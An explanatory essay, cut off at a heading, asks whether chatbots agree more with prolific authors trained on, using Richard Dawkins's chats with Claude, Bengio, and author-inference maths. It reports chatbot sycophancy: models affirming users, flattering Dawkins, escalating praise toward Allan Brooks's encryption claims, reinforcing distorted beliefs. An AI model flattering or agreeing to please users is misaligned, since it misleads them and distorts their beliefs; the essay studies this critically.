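# Do language models agree more with public figures whose writing they were trained on?

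## What the claim says and what would have to be true

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which companies train on enormous collections of books, news articles, web pages and forum threads. Most people contribute almost nothing to these collections, but a few contribute a great deal because they have published for decades or because others quote them constantly. Some of these authors report that chatbots understand them unusually well or agree with them unusually readily. One proposed explanation is that the model learned from so much of the author's writing that it reproduces the author's own style, framings and views, which the author mistakes for understanding.

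Suppose an essayist who has written about cities for thirty years opens a new chat, with no history and no name attached, and asks whether her town should charge for street parking. The chatbot favours charging and describes parking spaces as public land that somebody is occupying, which is the argument she has made since the 1990s. It may agree with her because it was trained on her columns. But it might give the same reply to everyone, or the wording of her question might have hinted at the answer she wanted.

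Prolific writers disagree about how much their writing influences language models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *You Should Write More Online*, says that by publishing, he gets AI companies to make their models "ever more like, and useful to, me". The economist Tyler Cowen, in *If you are reading this, AI, please be kind*, expects AI systems to read a writer's work and build a model of the writer. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* is much more doubtful. Its author expects a single essay to be "a drop in the ocean" and hates what chatbots produce when he asks for his own style.

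### How a chatbot gets its text and its manner

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. *How AI gets its character*, a lay guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes this stage as building a document completer. Completing documents well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some internal model of him.

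A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. *The many masks LLMs wear*, from Understanding AI, explains that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What's the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common online.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained a model on chat sessions that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank competing replies and used the rankings to push the model towards the replies they preferred. Fine-tuning is a broader term that means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it in post-training, and researchers use it to study how a particular body of writing changes a model.

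Memorization means that a model has stored training text well enough to reproduce it word for word, or nearly so. A model can learn from a text without memorizing it. It might be unable to recite even one paragraph by the essayist and still have learned that she wants drivers to pay.

Persona simulation is producing what a particular person or character would say. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their values stay the same. A request for an essay in the style of Orwell explicitly asks for simulation. Marks and colleagues argue that ordinary chats involve it too, because the model simulates a character they call the Assistant. In their account, post-training draws this character from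 the many learned in pretraining and then refines it. The assistant's default answer is what it says when it has no information about the user and no role to play.

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that a chatbot gives to please the user rather than because it is warranted. Researchers measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false facts, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user has framed a request for advice. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a strict definition, in which agreement with a user's claim is sycophantic if the claim is false and genuine if it is true. For example, a chatbot that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 is being sycophantic.

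The parking question has no *y\**. But the same paper describes sycophantic agreement as echoing a claim instead of giving the answer the model would otherwise produce. That test can be applied to opinions by using the model's default answer as the baseline. A chatbot that recommends parking charges to the essayist is being sycophantic if it does so only after she has revealed her view, but not if it recommends them to everyone.

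### Style, framing and view

An author can recognize her own style, framing or view in a model's reply, and each needs a separate measurement. Style is how something is worded, framing is the choice of terms and comparisons that set up the question, and view is what the text asserts. Suppose the essayist once wrote, "Free parking is a rent holiday for cars. Who voted for it?" The style is a short statement followed by a question. The framing presents parking as a matter of land and rent. The view is that drivers should pay to park.

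A reply can share her style, her framing or her view without sharing the other two. "Free parking keeps the high street alive. Who would kill it?" has only her style. "The town is letting out public land, and it should go on letting it rent-free to the night-shift nurses who need it" has her framing but the opposite view. "Yes, charge, because the buses would run on time" has only her view. The reply about the nurses might please her because it shares her framing, but a yes-or-no survey would score it as disagreement.

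In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between two kinds of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model flatters the user or affirms what the user has done. In perspective sycophancy, the model shifts its answer towards the user's viewpoint, which can happen through framing alone. For example, a chatbot may describe a news story from a conservative's perspective without endorsing any conservative position.

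### The steps the claim needs

For the essayist's experience to have the proposed cause, five things must hold:

1. The model has learned her text.
2. It can reproduce her style, her framings or her views.
3. Something in the chat brings them out. Either the model recognizes her, or its default answer already leans her way.
4. She feels understood.
5. The feeling is mistaken.

The claim as a whole is less likely to be true than its steps suggest when considered one at a time. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three.

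Authors can partly check the first step. After Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, a searchable list of the works eligible for compensation went online. In *am i in ai*, the academic Richard Coyne (2025) reports finding six of his own works on it. Being listed makes it more likely that a book was used in training, but does not prove that a given model learned from it or show how much the model retained. The amount of an author's writing in the training data may also matter. Laura Beers (2026) asked Claude for an essay in her style, struggled to recognize herself in the result, and wondered whether one book had given the model too little material.

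A model can learn to recognize an author's writing without learning to imitate it well, as one trial with one author shows. A writer for Understanding AI gave 143 words of a new column by a colleague, Timothy B. Lee, to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which was released before the column existed. The model named Lee as the author, but its continuation of the column was a poor imitation of him.

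The third step could happen through recognition or through the model's defaults, and the expected results differ. The model could recognize the essayist from her name in the chat or from her prose alone, since a guess about who is writing makes the next words easier to predict. It would then answer her differently from a stranger who asked the same question in other words. On the default route, her columns have shifted the assistant's answers toward her opinions for everyone, including her opponents.

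*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives the default route some support. It fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters, which said nothing directly about the assistant, and found that the characters' traits could still pass to the assistant. Writing about people can therefore change the default voice. But fine-tuning concentrates training on a small set of texts, whereas one essayist's columns make up a tiny share of a pretraining corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also reports a view that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, which would count against any single author dominating.

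The feeling of being understood can arise without memorized text. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry*, Richard Dawkins (2026) describes being moved by Claude's grasp of a novel he was still writing. The earlier steps do not settle whether such a feeling is mistaken. A model trained on thirty years of the essayist's columns might correctly predict her position on a new tram line, and it would be odd to call that a complete failure to understand her. But she would be wrong to take the reply as independent support for her views, or as proof that the chatbot had followed a point she had never made before.

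Mishra (2026), in an open letter to Dawkins in *This View of Life*, offers a reason why such errors come easily. Between people, fluency and warmth are informative because fluency takes years of study and warmth takes attention that could have gone to someone else. A chatbot produces both without that study or attention, so a reader who treats them as evidence of a mind is applying a rule that worked in every earlier conversation. The argument would apply equally to an author nobody has heard of, so it supports the last step but not the first.

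### Three rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that chatbots flatter everyone. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study of personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In 42% of cases, models affirmed conduct that the forum's users had judged wrong. This approval did not depend on the people having a body of published work. If flattery explains the essayist's experience, chatbots will respond just as warmly to a novice who shares her opinion, and to the essayist when she argues the opposite.

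A model may also agree with an author because both draw on the same pool of educated, mostly English-language writing and so arrive at similar assumptions, without the author's own work having influenced the model. A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues, summarized in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), found that the major GPT models' values were closer to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries than to those of many others. Understanding AI suggests that chatbots' left-leaning tendencies probably come from pretraining data that the companies largely have in common. This explanation is hard to rule out because the people with the most text in the corpus tend to belong to the milieu that produced it. The most informative cases are therefore people who don't fit that pattern, either an unknown who shares the author's background or a much-published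 author from well outside it.

The remaining rival explanation is post-training. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for intellectual curiosity, warmth, playful wit and directness, and for a core identity that stays the same across conversations. Many writers would enjoy talking to a model with these traits whether or not it had been trained on their books. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that three models had different default characters. Gemma's was calm and methodical, Qwen's was more like a teacher, and Llama's was socially adept and warm. Post-training also influences style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), most models converged on certain stylistic patterns, and base models often came closer to human writing than their post-trained versions did, though this varied by language. According to Astral Codex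 Ten, companies' training will probably outweigh the corpus on sensitive subjects such as religion.

Still, part of the assistant's character comes from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining still changed the finished assistant's behaviour. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions of character in the base version of Gemma as in the post-trained one. So post-training places the assistant within a range of characters learned from the corpus. Both studies concern broad traits and types, such as the consultant or the jester, so they don't show whether an individual columnist's writing makes any difference.

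The explanations part company once an unknown writer joins the comparison, or once somebody changes the conditions of the chat.

| Source of the fit | Famous author | Unknown writer | What should remove the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's text, through recognition | Close, down to her own framings | None beyond the ordinary | Hiding her name and disguising her prose |
| Author's text, through the default answer | Present from the first reply | The same answers, welcome to anyone who shares her views | Training the model without her text |
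| Sycophancy towards everyone | Warm agreement | Equally warm agreement | Hiding the user's opinion |
| Shared milieu | Good if she belongs to it | Equally good if he belongs to it | Choosing authors from elsewhere |
| Voice set in post-training | Good if she likes the assistant's character | Equally good if he likes it | Using a base model |

These routes can mix, and one mixture is important. A model might recognize the essayist, infer her opinions from what it learned in pretraining, and then agree with them to please her. Her writing would contribute to the agreement by helping the model flatter her. Hiding her identity would end the effect, as it would on the pure recognition route, so a researcher would need another test to tell the two apart. The researcher would have to ask the model what she thinks, naming her as a third party, and compare the answer with what the model says when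 she appears to be the one asking.

No single study needs to cover every step from the training corpus to a person's feeling of being understood. Tests of verbatim recall bear on the first step and imitation tests on the second. Author-recognition tests bear on one half of the third step, and experiments that add or remove training text bear on the other half. Psychologists can study the feeling of being understood with people who have never published anything. Each result, positive or negative, bears only on the step it tests. If models proved unable to recognize authors from their prose, the recognition route would work only in chats that reveal a name, but the default route would be unaffected. Similarly, Llama's success with Lee's 143 words is evidence that a base model can recognize a writer, but it doesn't show whether a finished assistant would agree with him.

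## What writers and public figures report

Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, has given one of the fullest accounts of feeling understood by a chatbot. In spring 2026 he talked with Claude for nearly two days and described the experience in the online magazine UnHerd. He gave Claude the text of a novel he was writing, which it read in a few seconds. Dawkins found in its replies "a level of understanding so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent" that he exclaimed, "you may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* (2026), a hostile post by the biologist PZ Myers on the blog Pharyngula, reproduces the passage.

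Dawkins did not publish those replies, and Defector's *The Claude Delusion* remarks that readers are left to imagine them. Nobody else can therefore judge whether the chatbot understood the novel or merely praised it, or whether its comments sounded like him. His essay says much more about how the conversation felt. He named the chatbot Claudia and felt he had gained a friend. He forgot that he was talking to a machine and worried about trying its patience with too many questions. When restless legs got him out of bed one night, Claudia told him it was glad, then explained that it was glad he had come back. Dawkins replied that this suggested it valued their friendship.

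Dawkins drew a conclusion about Claude's consciousness, not about whether it understood him, but his reasons show what impressed him. He takes Alan Turing's proposal that a machine can be said to think if its conversation passes for a person's, and extends it to consciousness. He adds that the longer and more searching the questioning, the stronger the case. Claude had written him sonnets on the Forth Bridge in the styles of Kipling, Keats and Betjeman, among others, and he asks what more a doubter could want. He also argues that if a machine can do all this without being conscious, natural selection could presumably have built competent animals without consciousness too, and biologists need to explain why it didn't. Haggstrom, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, considers most of the mockery of Dawkins unfair. He thinks Dawkins hedges reasonably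 and is unusually honest about a reaction that many other users are having.

On the question Dawkins cared about most, whether they were conscious, the chatbots did not simply repeat his opinion. Claude told him it did not know whether it had an inner life. In an earlier exchange, ChatGPT had said it was not conscious, but Dawkins disagreed, writing "That settles it. You ARE conscious!", according to Gizmodo's *The Father of Memetics Has Become a Meme About AI Psychosis*.

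### The letters between Claudia and Claudius

A few days later, in *When Claudia met Claudius*, Dawkins (2026) published letters between Claudia and a second Claude, which he had passed between them. The letters contain many of his expressions. "Mothership" is his word for the training every Claude goes through before release. He had compared the limits on Claude's opinions to those on a cabinet minister who has to follow the party line, and in the letters "the Cabinet minister's hedge" means a noncommittal answer. Putting on "the debugging suit" means checking one's facts, a phrase that comes from a legend about the computer scientist Charles Simonyi.

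Dawkins's footnotes trace each of these framings to something he had said in the chats, and he calls the result a "private language" that grew up between him and Claudia. The training explanation would also predict that a writer's framings come back to him, but someone with no published writing who coined a few phrases over three days of conversation would probably get them back too. Dawkins's books may have contributed, but the chats are enough to explain these examples.

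Dawkins knew about sycophancy and tried to test for it. He opened two new chats and asked one Claude to agree that Donald Trump was the worst president in American history, and the other to agree that he was the best. Both gave much the same answer, listing arguments on each side and committing to neither. The test is sensible, and its result counts against the idea that Claude agrees with whatever a question suggests.

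The experiment used two new Claudes that had no history with Dawkins, whereas Claudia had spent days talking with him and he complained about hedging. When he told Claudia about the experiment, it said it was "embarrassed" by the other two, and in the letters it calls "best ever" indefensible by any serious scholarly measure. Claudia also had some hint of his politics if he had already made his joke about a gathering of Claudes comparing their humans. In the joke, one Claude calls its human a complete idiot, and another says its own is even worse because he is Donald Trump. Claudia may have shifted towards Dawkins's view, or it may have given an answer that anyone could get by pressing hard enough. Testing a Claude after three days of conversation with an admirer of Trump would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

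The chatbots raised the possibility of drift. One letter mentions an automated reminder about long conversations, which told the model to check whether its replies were still anchored in what it knew to be true. Dawkins's footnote on the reminder reads, "Not sure what this is about. Perhaps the mothership getting bossy." Claudia thought the replies were still anchored, but added that a Claude that had drifted would think the same.

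Dawkins also had criticisms. A second Claude, which he called Claudius, took him through a long diagnosis of a broken hearing aid and missed the cause, which a human specialist spotted at once. He scolded Claudia for reciting facts about the star Aldebaran when he had asked what time it was there and wanted a point about relativity. A couple of years earlier, he recalls, ChatGPT had told him that the geneticist Helen Spurway, whom he had never met, married him after her first husband died. A model can evidently invent facts about a famous person even when plenty has been written about him.

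### How his critics explain it

Most of the critics blamed flattery. The blog Coagulopath collects Claude's warmest lines, such as "Your prediction about the future feels right to me", and asks whether Dawkins has never met a person who agreed with all his statements and laughed at all his jokes. When Dawkins asked Claude about its sense of before and after, it called this "possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone has ever asked" about its existence. The compliments continued when the chatbots Claudia and Claudius were supposedly writing to each other, though both had been told that Dawkins would carry the letters. Landymore's *The Situation With Richard Dawkins' AI Girlfriend Just Got Way Weirder* quotes "Three days with Richard will do that", Claudius's explanation of why Claudia had been so perceptive.

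Fame could make flattery more effective. Landymore suggests in *Richard Dawkins One-Shotted By AI Girl* that prominent intellectuals have good reason to think themselves clever, so they are impressed by a machine that can discuss any obscure subject they raise while praising them. If so, the flattery works because of what the famous person expects, regardless of how much of his writing was in the training data.

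Several critics brought up training data. Defector compares Claude's remarks about consciousness to a perfectly fine undergraduate paper and points out that people have argued about the subject for years in forums and philosophy journals, so ideas that were new to Dawkins could look like the model's own. Mishra makes a similar point about the novel. A model trained on literary criticism can respond like a serious reader, and Dawkins had learned from a lifetime of books to take such responses as evidence of a mind. Mishra thinks this expertise made him easier to fool. Marcus, in *Richard Dawkins and The Claude Delusion*, and Pharyngula attribute the whole exchange to mimicry of human text in general.

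None of these critics suggests that Claude impressed Dawkins because it had learned from his books. This is a little surprising, since he is plausibly overrepresented in training data, but it is weak evidence either way because the critics were mostly arguing about consciousness. The published conversation also gave them little reason to think of his books. Much of it is about Turing, Thomas Nagel's question about what it is like to be a bat, and the computer HAL in *2001*, all of which other people have written about at length.

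In *The impressive thing about AI isn't whether it thinks*, the philosopher Rabinowitz suggests that Claude responded to Dawkins as a friend and to him as a sceptic because that was how each man approached it, which is a more interesting explanation than flattery. He calls the two conversations "calibrated mirrors". In December 2025, five months before Dawkins's essay, Rabinowitz asked Claude to check an article he had written about AI hype, and they went on to talk about Claude's nature. He invited it to choose its own name, citing a robot in a novella that names itself and people who shed slave names. Claude declined, saying that a new name would feel more performative than keeping the old one and that it could not tell a real preference from the easiest reply.

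Rabinowitz thinks the understanding is still real. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was reading small movements in his questioners, so he understood their expectations even though he didn't understand sums. In the same way, Rabinowitz argues, a system that can work out which answer a particular person will respect understands that person, whether or not it has any inner experience.

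The two men's experiences are hard to compare because they used different versions of Claude, and one proposed a name while the other asked whether Claude wanted one. The mirror explanation also fits either outcome. Rabinowitz concluded that Claude refused a new name because it had guessed that this would please him, but he could have said it was pleasing the user if it had accepted. His account would be more convincing if he had predicted the refusal. Even if he is right, Claude needed only the article and the conversation to guess what would please him.

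A smaller case shows how easily a writer can get his own position back from a chatbot. Jerry Coyne, the biologist who wrote Why Evolution Is True's *Dawkins* (2026), disagreed mildly with his friend's conclusion and asked Grok for a Shakespearean sonnet about the stupidity of people who think sex is a spectrum. Grok built the poem around gametes ("Small sperm, large egg"), which his request had not mentioned. Coyne thought it far better than anything he could write. His request supplied the opinion, and gametes are a standard argument on his side of the dispute, so Grok could have written the sonnet without having learned anything from him. He did not take it as a sign that Grok agreed with him, perhaps because he had so clearly asked for that opinion.

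### Bengio's imaginary colleague

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025 that chatbots were of little use for judging his research ideas. He said their feedback was skewed towards pleasing him when he presented the ideas as his own. The criticism improved when he began telling them that the ideas came from a colleague.

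Bengio's approach is closer to an experiment than anything in Dawkins's essays, because he kept the idea the same and changed whose it was said to be. But that change removes a famous name, if the chatbot had been given one, and also implies that the person asking has less to lose from a harsh answer. A student could use the same trick without being famous. To test whether his identity matters, Bengio would have to present an idea as his own under his real name and then under an unknown one.

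### Writing for the models

Gwern and Tyler Cowen want models to learn from them. Gwern hopes for models that are both more like him and more useful to him. A model that has learned from his essays on statistics might be more useful to him because it can draw on the background to his questions, even if it reaches different conclusions. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described writing as a way of voting on what the models become, so he hopes to influence the answers they give by default.

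Cowen is more interested in being known. He has written that AI could give a writer's grandchildren and great-grandchildren a fairly good simulation of the writer's thinking, long after human readers have forgotten the books. This requires persona simulation, which a model can do without agreeing with him.

Both men assume that their writing influences language models, and they write with that in mind. Their confidence helps explain why an author might want to be in the training data, but it also gives them a reason to notice when a chatbot seems to know them. Their hopes for future models aren't evidence of whether a current one gives them better answers than it gives their readers.

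### Authors who dislike their imitations

Other writers have disliked models' imitations of them. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, has published many essays online, and other bloggers often copy his style. He dislikes chatbots' attempts at it, which is some evidence against the idea that a large quantity of text is enough to make an author feel understood.

In January 2023 a fan sent the songwriter Nick Cave lyrics that ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave". Cave replied in his newsletter that the song was "bullshit" and "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". He argued that songs come out of suffering and that data does not suffer. Salman Rushdie tried a similar experiment with his own style and was reassured by how bad the result was. He said that nobody who had read a page of his work would think he had written it.

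These reactions are as hard to interpret as Dawkins's delight. Rushdie complained that the imitation didn't sound like him, which suggests that the model had not learned his style or could not produce it on request. Cave objected to where the song came from, so his complaint would apply even to a perfect imitation. The sinners and saints in the imitation do appear in Cave's own songs, so ChatGPT had picked up some of his vocabulary. Both men were also judging early versions of ChatGPT, and models have improved greatly since.

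An author may also be a poor judge of imitations of their own writing. People often dislike recordings of their own voice that their friends recognize immediately. Alexander could have disliked the imitation because it was poor, or because it exaggerated habits he would rather not have. His readers might be better able to tell which.

Alexander and Rushdie also asked for something different from what Dawkins did. They wanted an imitation of their writing and judged it as one, with their professional pride engaged, whereas Dawkins wanted the model to read and discuss his work. A model might imitate Rushdie badly and still discuss his latest chapter in a way he found perceptive. So the rejections count against the claim that models reproduce an author's style well, but they don't show that the same authors would feel misunderstood in conversation.

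### A resemblance to thousands of people

Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, thinks ChatGPT writes like him without being asked to imitate anyone. After readers told him that his work looked machine-made, he responded in December 2025 with *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*. He traces the resemblance to Kenyan schools, where teachers rewarded proverbs, an impressive vocabulary and balanced sentences, in a formal English inherited from British rule. In his account, models sound like a good Kenyan pupil because they learned from a great deal of formal English.

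Olang's argument would hold even if none of his articles were in the training data. Thousands of people who sat the same examinations could make the same complaint, and most of them have published nothing. If he is right, an author can correctly notice that a chatbot sounds like her but wrongly credit her own writing, when the resemblance comes from her education. His argument is about style, and it leaves open whether ChatGPT would share the opinions of educated Kenyans.

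*I'm Suing Anthropic for Unauthorized Use of My Personality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a joke of the same confusion. Its narrator, who has a matcha latte and a favourite coffee shop, claims that Claude has stolen their personality. The joke depends on readers knowing several people who fit the same description. The post quotes an article that lists Claude's favourite books, including *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and *Invisible Cities*, and argues that the model infers a whole persona from cultural signals in its training data.

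### Who gets to tell the story

These accounts show that the experience happens and that it takes several forms. Dawkins felt he had a friend, Bengio felt humoured and Olang felt copied. The accounts don't show how common these reactions are, because publishers favour striking stories. UnHerd will print an essay by Richard Dawkins about a chatbot that moved him, but probably would not print one about a chatbot he found mildly helpful. The rejections were selected in a similar way, since a famous novelist who scorns a machine imitation of himself is newsworthy. Writers such as Cave also have a stake in the answer, because they earn their living by being hard to replace.

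The stories also leave out everyone who isn't famous. Haggstrom guesses that thousands and probably millions of users are having experiences like Dawkins's. Gizmodo cites a preprint on something narrower and more alarming than feeling understood. Based on millions of chats with Claude, the preprint found that Claude reinforced seriously distorted beliefs in conversations with thousands of people a day.

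A few writers have started to run tests instead of relying on impressions. The journalist Kelsey Piper, for example, checks whether models can name her from her prose. Dawkins could have run a similar test by submitting his novel under an invented name, in a new chat, alongside a first-time novelist's manuscript, and asking a friend to compare the replies.

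## Why a text predictor might come to model an author

In pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody tells the model who wrote the document. But different people continue the same sentence differently, so a model that can infer something about the writer will predict the next token better.

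Suppose a document contains the words "Free parking is a". Most writers would continue with "perk", "right" or "magnet for shoppers", but an essayist who has argued for parking charges for thirty years might well write "rent holiday". Say she would choose "rent" as the next word one time in five, and everyone else one time in a thousand. If the model estimates a 1% chance that she is the author, it should give "rent" a probability of about 0.3%. If the preceding paragraphs have raised that estimate to 73%, it should give "rent" about 15%.

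Those figures come from an average over possible authors, weighted by how likely each of them is:

P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | author, text so far) × P(author | text so far)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means adding up the terms for every possible author. Under Bayes's rule, the weight on each author is proportional to the prior probability that she wrote the document, before any of it has been read, multiplied by the probability that she would have written these particular words. An author with more text in the corpus has a higher prior.

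Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used an average of this form to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Their hidden variable is a "concept", such as the usual layout of a short online biography, but an author can fill the same role in the mathematics. They proved that the weight concentrates on the right concept as examples accumulate, if the evidence in each example outweighs the error caused by the prompt's unfamiliar format. That condition matters for the essayist because a hurried chat question looks rather unlike a column. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the right concept, which would not hold for a writer missing from the corpus.

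The formula describes an ideal predictor, and a real network might fall well short of it. Andreas (2022) tested whether training on text alone could produce this kind of inference in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The training text was a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets even where they contradicted each other. The articles had no labels showing who wrote them. Yet a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type of author, it generated that type's statements 89% of the time.

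So the network had learned which beliefs go together and used those patterns to generate text. But it had to distinguish only three types of author, each of which supplied a third of the articles. Distinguishing one columnist among millions of writers is much harder, especially when her colleagues write about the same streets in similar prose. Andreas also grants that real models infer less cleanly than the toy model, since they sometimes contradict themselves within a single passage.

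### How a few words can identify a writer

Evidence about who wrote a passage can build up quickly. Suppose each word favours author A over the alternatives by 0.1 natural-log units, meaning the word is about 10% more probable if A wrote it. One such word is too little to identify a writer, but the logarithms add, so 125 words give 12.5 units and favour A by about 268,000 to 1. How confident the model should be in A also depends on A's prior probability.

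| Prior odds that A is the author | Probability of A after 125 words |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 96% |
| 1 to 100,000 | 73% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 21% |

Heavy representation therefore helps a model recognize an author even if her style is no more distinctive than anyone else's. It can also cause mistakes. Suppose the real writer is B, a little-known blogger who writes very much like A but has a hundredth of A's prior. If each word favours B over A by only 0.03 units, 125 words favour B by about 43 to 1, so an ideal predictor would still rate A as the more likely author. The two would become equally likely only after about 154 words. If B's writing never entered the corpus, a longer passage might not help at all, because the weight would tend to go to the most similar author in the corpus. Tests of author recognition should therefore look for cases where a model attributes an obscure writer's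 work to a prolific one.

The example treats words as independent, but they aren't. Anyone who writes "kerb" is likely to write "parking" soon afterwards, so the second word adds little evidence after the first. A correct calculation uses each word's probability given all the words before it, which usually makes later words count for less. If the 125 words provided half the evidence assumed above, A's chance at the middle prior would fall from 73% to about 0.5%.

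The advantage of 0.1 units per word is invented, but researchers could measure the real one. Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a method ("truesight" is a nickname for a model's ability to infer facts about a writer). Researchers would isolate the part of a model's internal activity that stays the same across one author's texts, force that pattern on the model while it predicts somebody else's writing, and record how much worse it does. The essay's example result, also invented, is 0.01 bits per character. At six characters a word, that is about 0.04 natural-log units per word, so A would need 300 words instead of 125 to produce the same evidence.

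### Simulators and role play

Some researchers have built a general account of language models on this reasoning. In September 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer Janus published an essay called "Simulators". It describes GPT as a simulator, which can produce characters with all sorts of opinions and goals without holding any of them itself. Astral Codex Ten explains that Janus thought this made GPT different from the designs earlier theorists had debated, such as the oracle, an AI that answers questions. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but are not responsible for the student's wrong answers.

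It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a base model agrees with the essayist, since some of the characters it can produce agree with her and others think parking should be free. Andreas similarly argues that when a model is trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs, the beliefs belong to the individual authors it represents, and there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have beliefs of its own.

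*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as an improvising actor who has not settled on a part. It illustrates this with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions chooses an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that has recorded no choice gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and each answer rules out more objects. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A conversation similarly narrows the range of characters the chatbot might be playing, and a user can steer this without meaning to.

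These accounts explain how the essayist's prose could lead a model to write in a version of her voice. When a base model continues one of her columns, the next sentence is also hers, so recognizing her leads directly to imitating her. In a chat, though, the model writes the other speaker's lines. Knowing who she is would help it predict her next question, but would change its reply only to the extent that the other speaker would answer her differently than they would answer a stranger. An interviewer who knows her books might use her vocabulary, and an opponent on a panel might use it to attack her, so author inference alone doesn't predict agreement.

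### When the assistant has a character of its own

Shanahan and colleagues say that they are mainly describing the base model. Post-training complicates their picture by making the Assistant the standard speaker.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B summarize 30 news articles in one sentence each while playing 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then read the summaries, either as one of the characters or as the ordinary Assistant, and had to say whether it had written them. As the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 89% to having written the librarian's summaries and 5% to the pirate's.

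When the model judged authorship while playing a flamboyant character, its answers depended on how much easier the text was to predict for that character than for the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other characters as the standard of comparison in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was still among the three best standards out of 23. G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, that the character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. In terms of the formula, post-training has given the Assistant a very large prior.

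The evidence is correlational and comes from a single model playing mostly stock characters. But G. also found that the prior can be overcome. When the Assistant read text in another character's voice, its surprise started high and faded as it read more. Marks and colleagues likewise report that some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved models away from the Assistant. They are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they warn that researchers may overestimate what survives from pretraining because those parts of a model may be the easiest to interpret.

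A fixed character makes a chatbot less likely to slip into the essayist's voice. It does not stop the model from inferring who she is, because the Assistant can adjust to the person it is talking to while keeping its own manner.

The Assistant's own replies also become part of the text the model is continuing. Understanding AI notes that one flattering reply makes another more likely, because the conversation now contains evidence that the speaker is a flatterer. The article describes Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter who began by asking ChatGPT about pi. The chatbot called one of his early remarks "incredibly insightful", and over several weeks it suggested that his mathematical ideas could break all known encryption. It is hard to be sure that this process explains his case, but it could make a chatbot seem to grow closer to a famous author over three days even if the model had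 never been trained on her books.

### How small one author's share is

In the default case, a stranger's question about parking contains none of the essayist's words, so any influence she has on the answer must come from the model's training on her columns.

Suppose she has published five million words, or about three 1,000-word columns a week for thirty-two years. At four tokens for every three words, that is roughly 6.7 million tokens. If the corpus contains 15 trillion tokens, her share is under one part in two million. The token ratio and corpus size are assumptions, but no reasonable change to them would make her share large. If the default answer were a simple average of opinions in the corpus, and 40% of the other text favoured parking charges, her writing would raise that figure by about 0.00003 of a percentage point.

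Scott Alexander's "drop in the ocean" remark in Astral Codex Ten is about this kind of dilution. He argues that a good essay for atheism would hardly affect a future model that averages everything people have written about religion. But a superintelligent model that thought the question through for itself would get far beyond anything in the essay. The essay would matter only to a model that was open to good arguments but unable to find them alone, and Alexander doubts that any theory of AI motivation would lead to such a model.

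Alexander also expects companies' own training to outweigh the corpus here. He says this training would affect religious opinions even if nobody intended it to, because teaching a model to be helpful seems to push it towards Buddhism. Training on something else could therefore remove an author's influence on the default as a side effect.

Alexander's dilemma about averaging and independent thought concerns a future superintelligence. It is less convincing for current models, which reason to some extent but also rely heavily on what people have written. A text predictor's average over the corpus also varies, because the weights in the mixture formula depend on the text so far. A question about the price of kerb space, for example, gives more weight to people who write about kerb space. The essayist's share of all text therefore matters much less than her share of the text relevant to the question.

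### What could make the share larger

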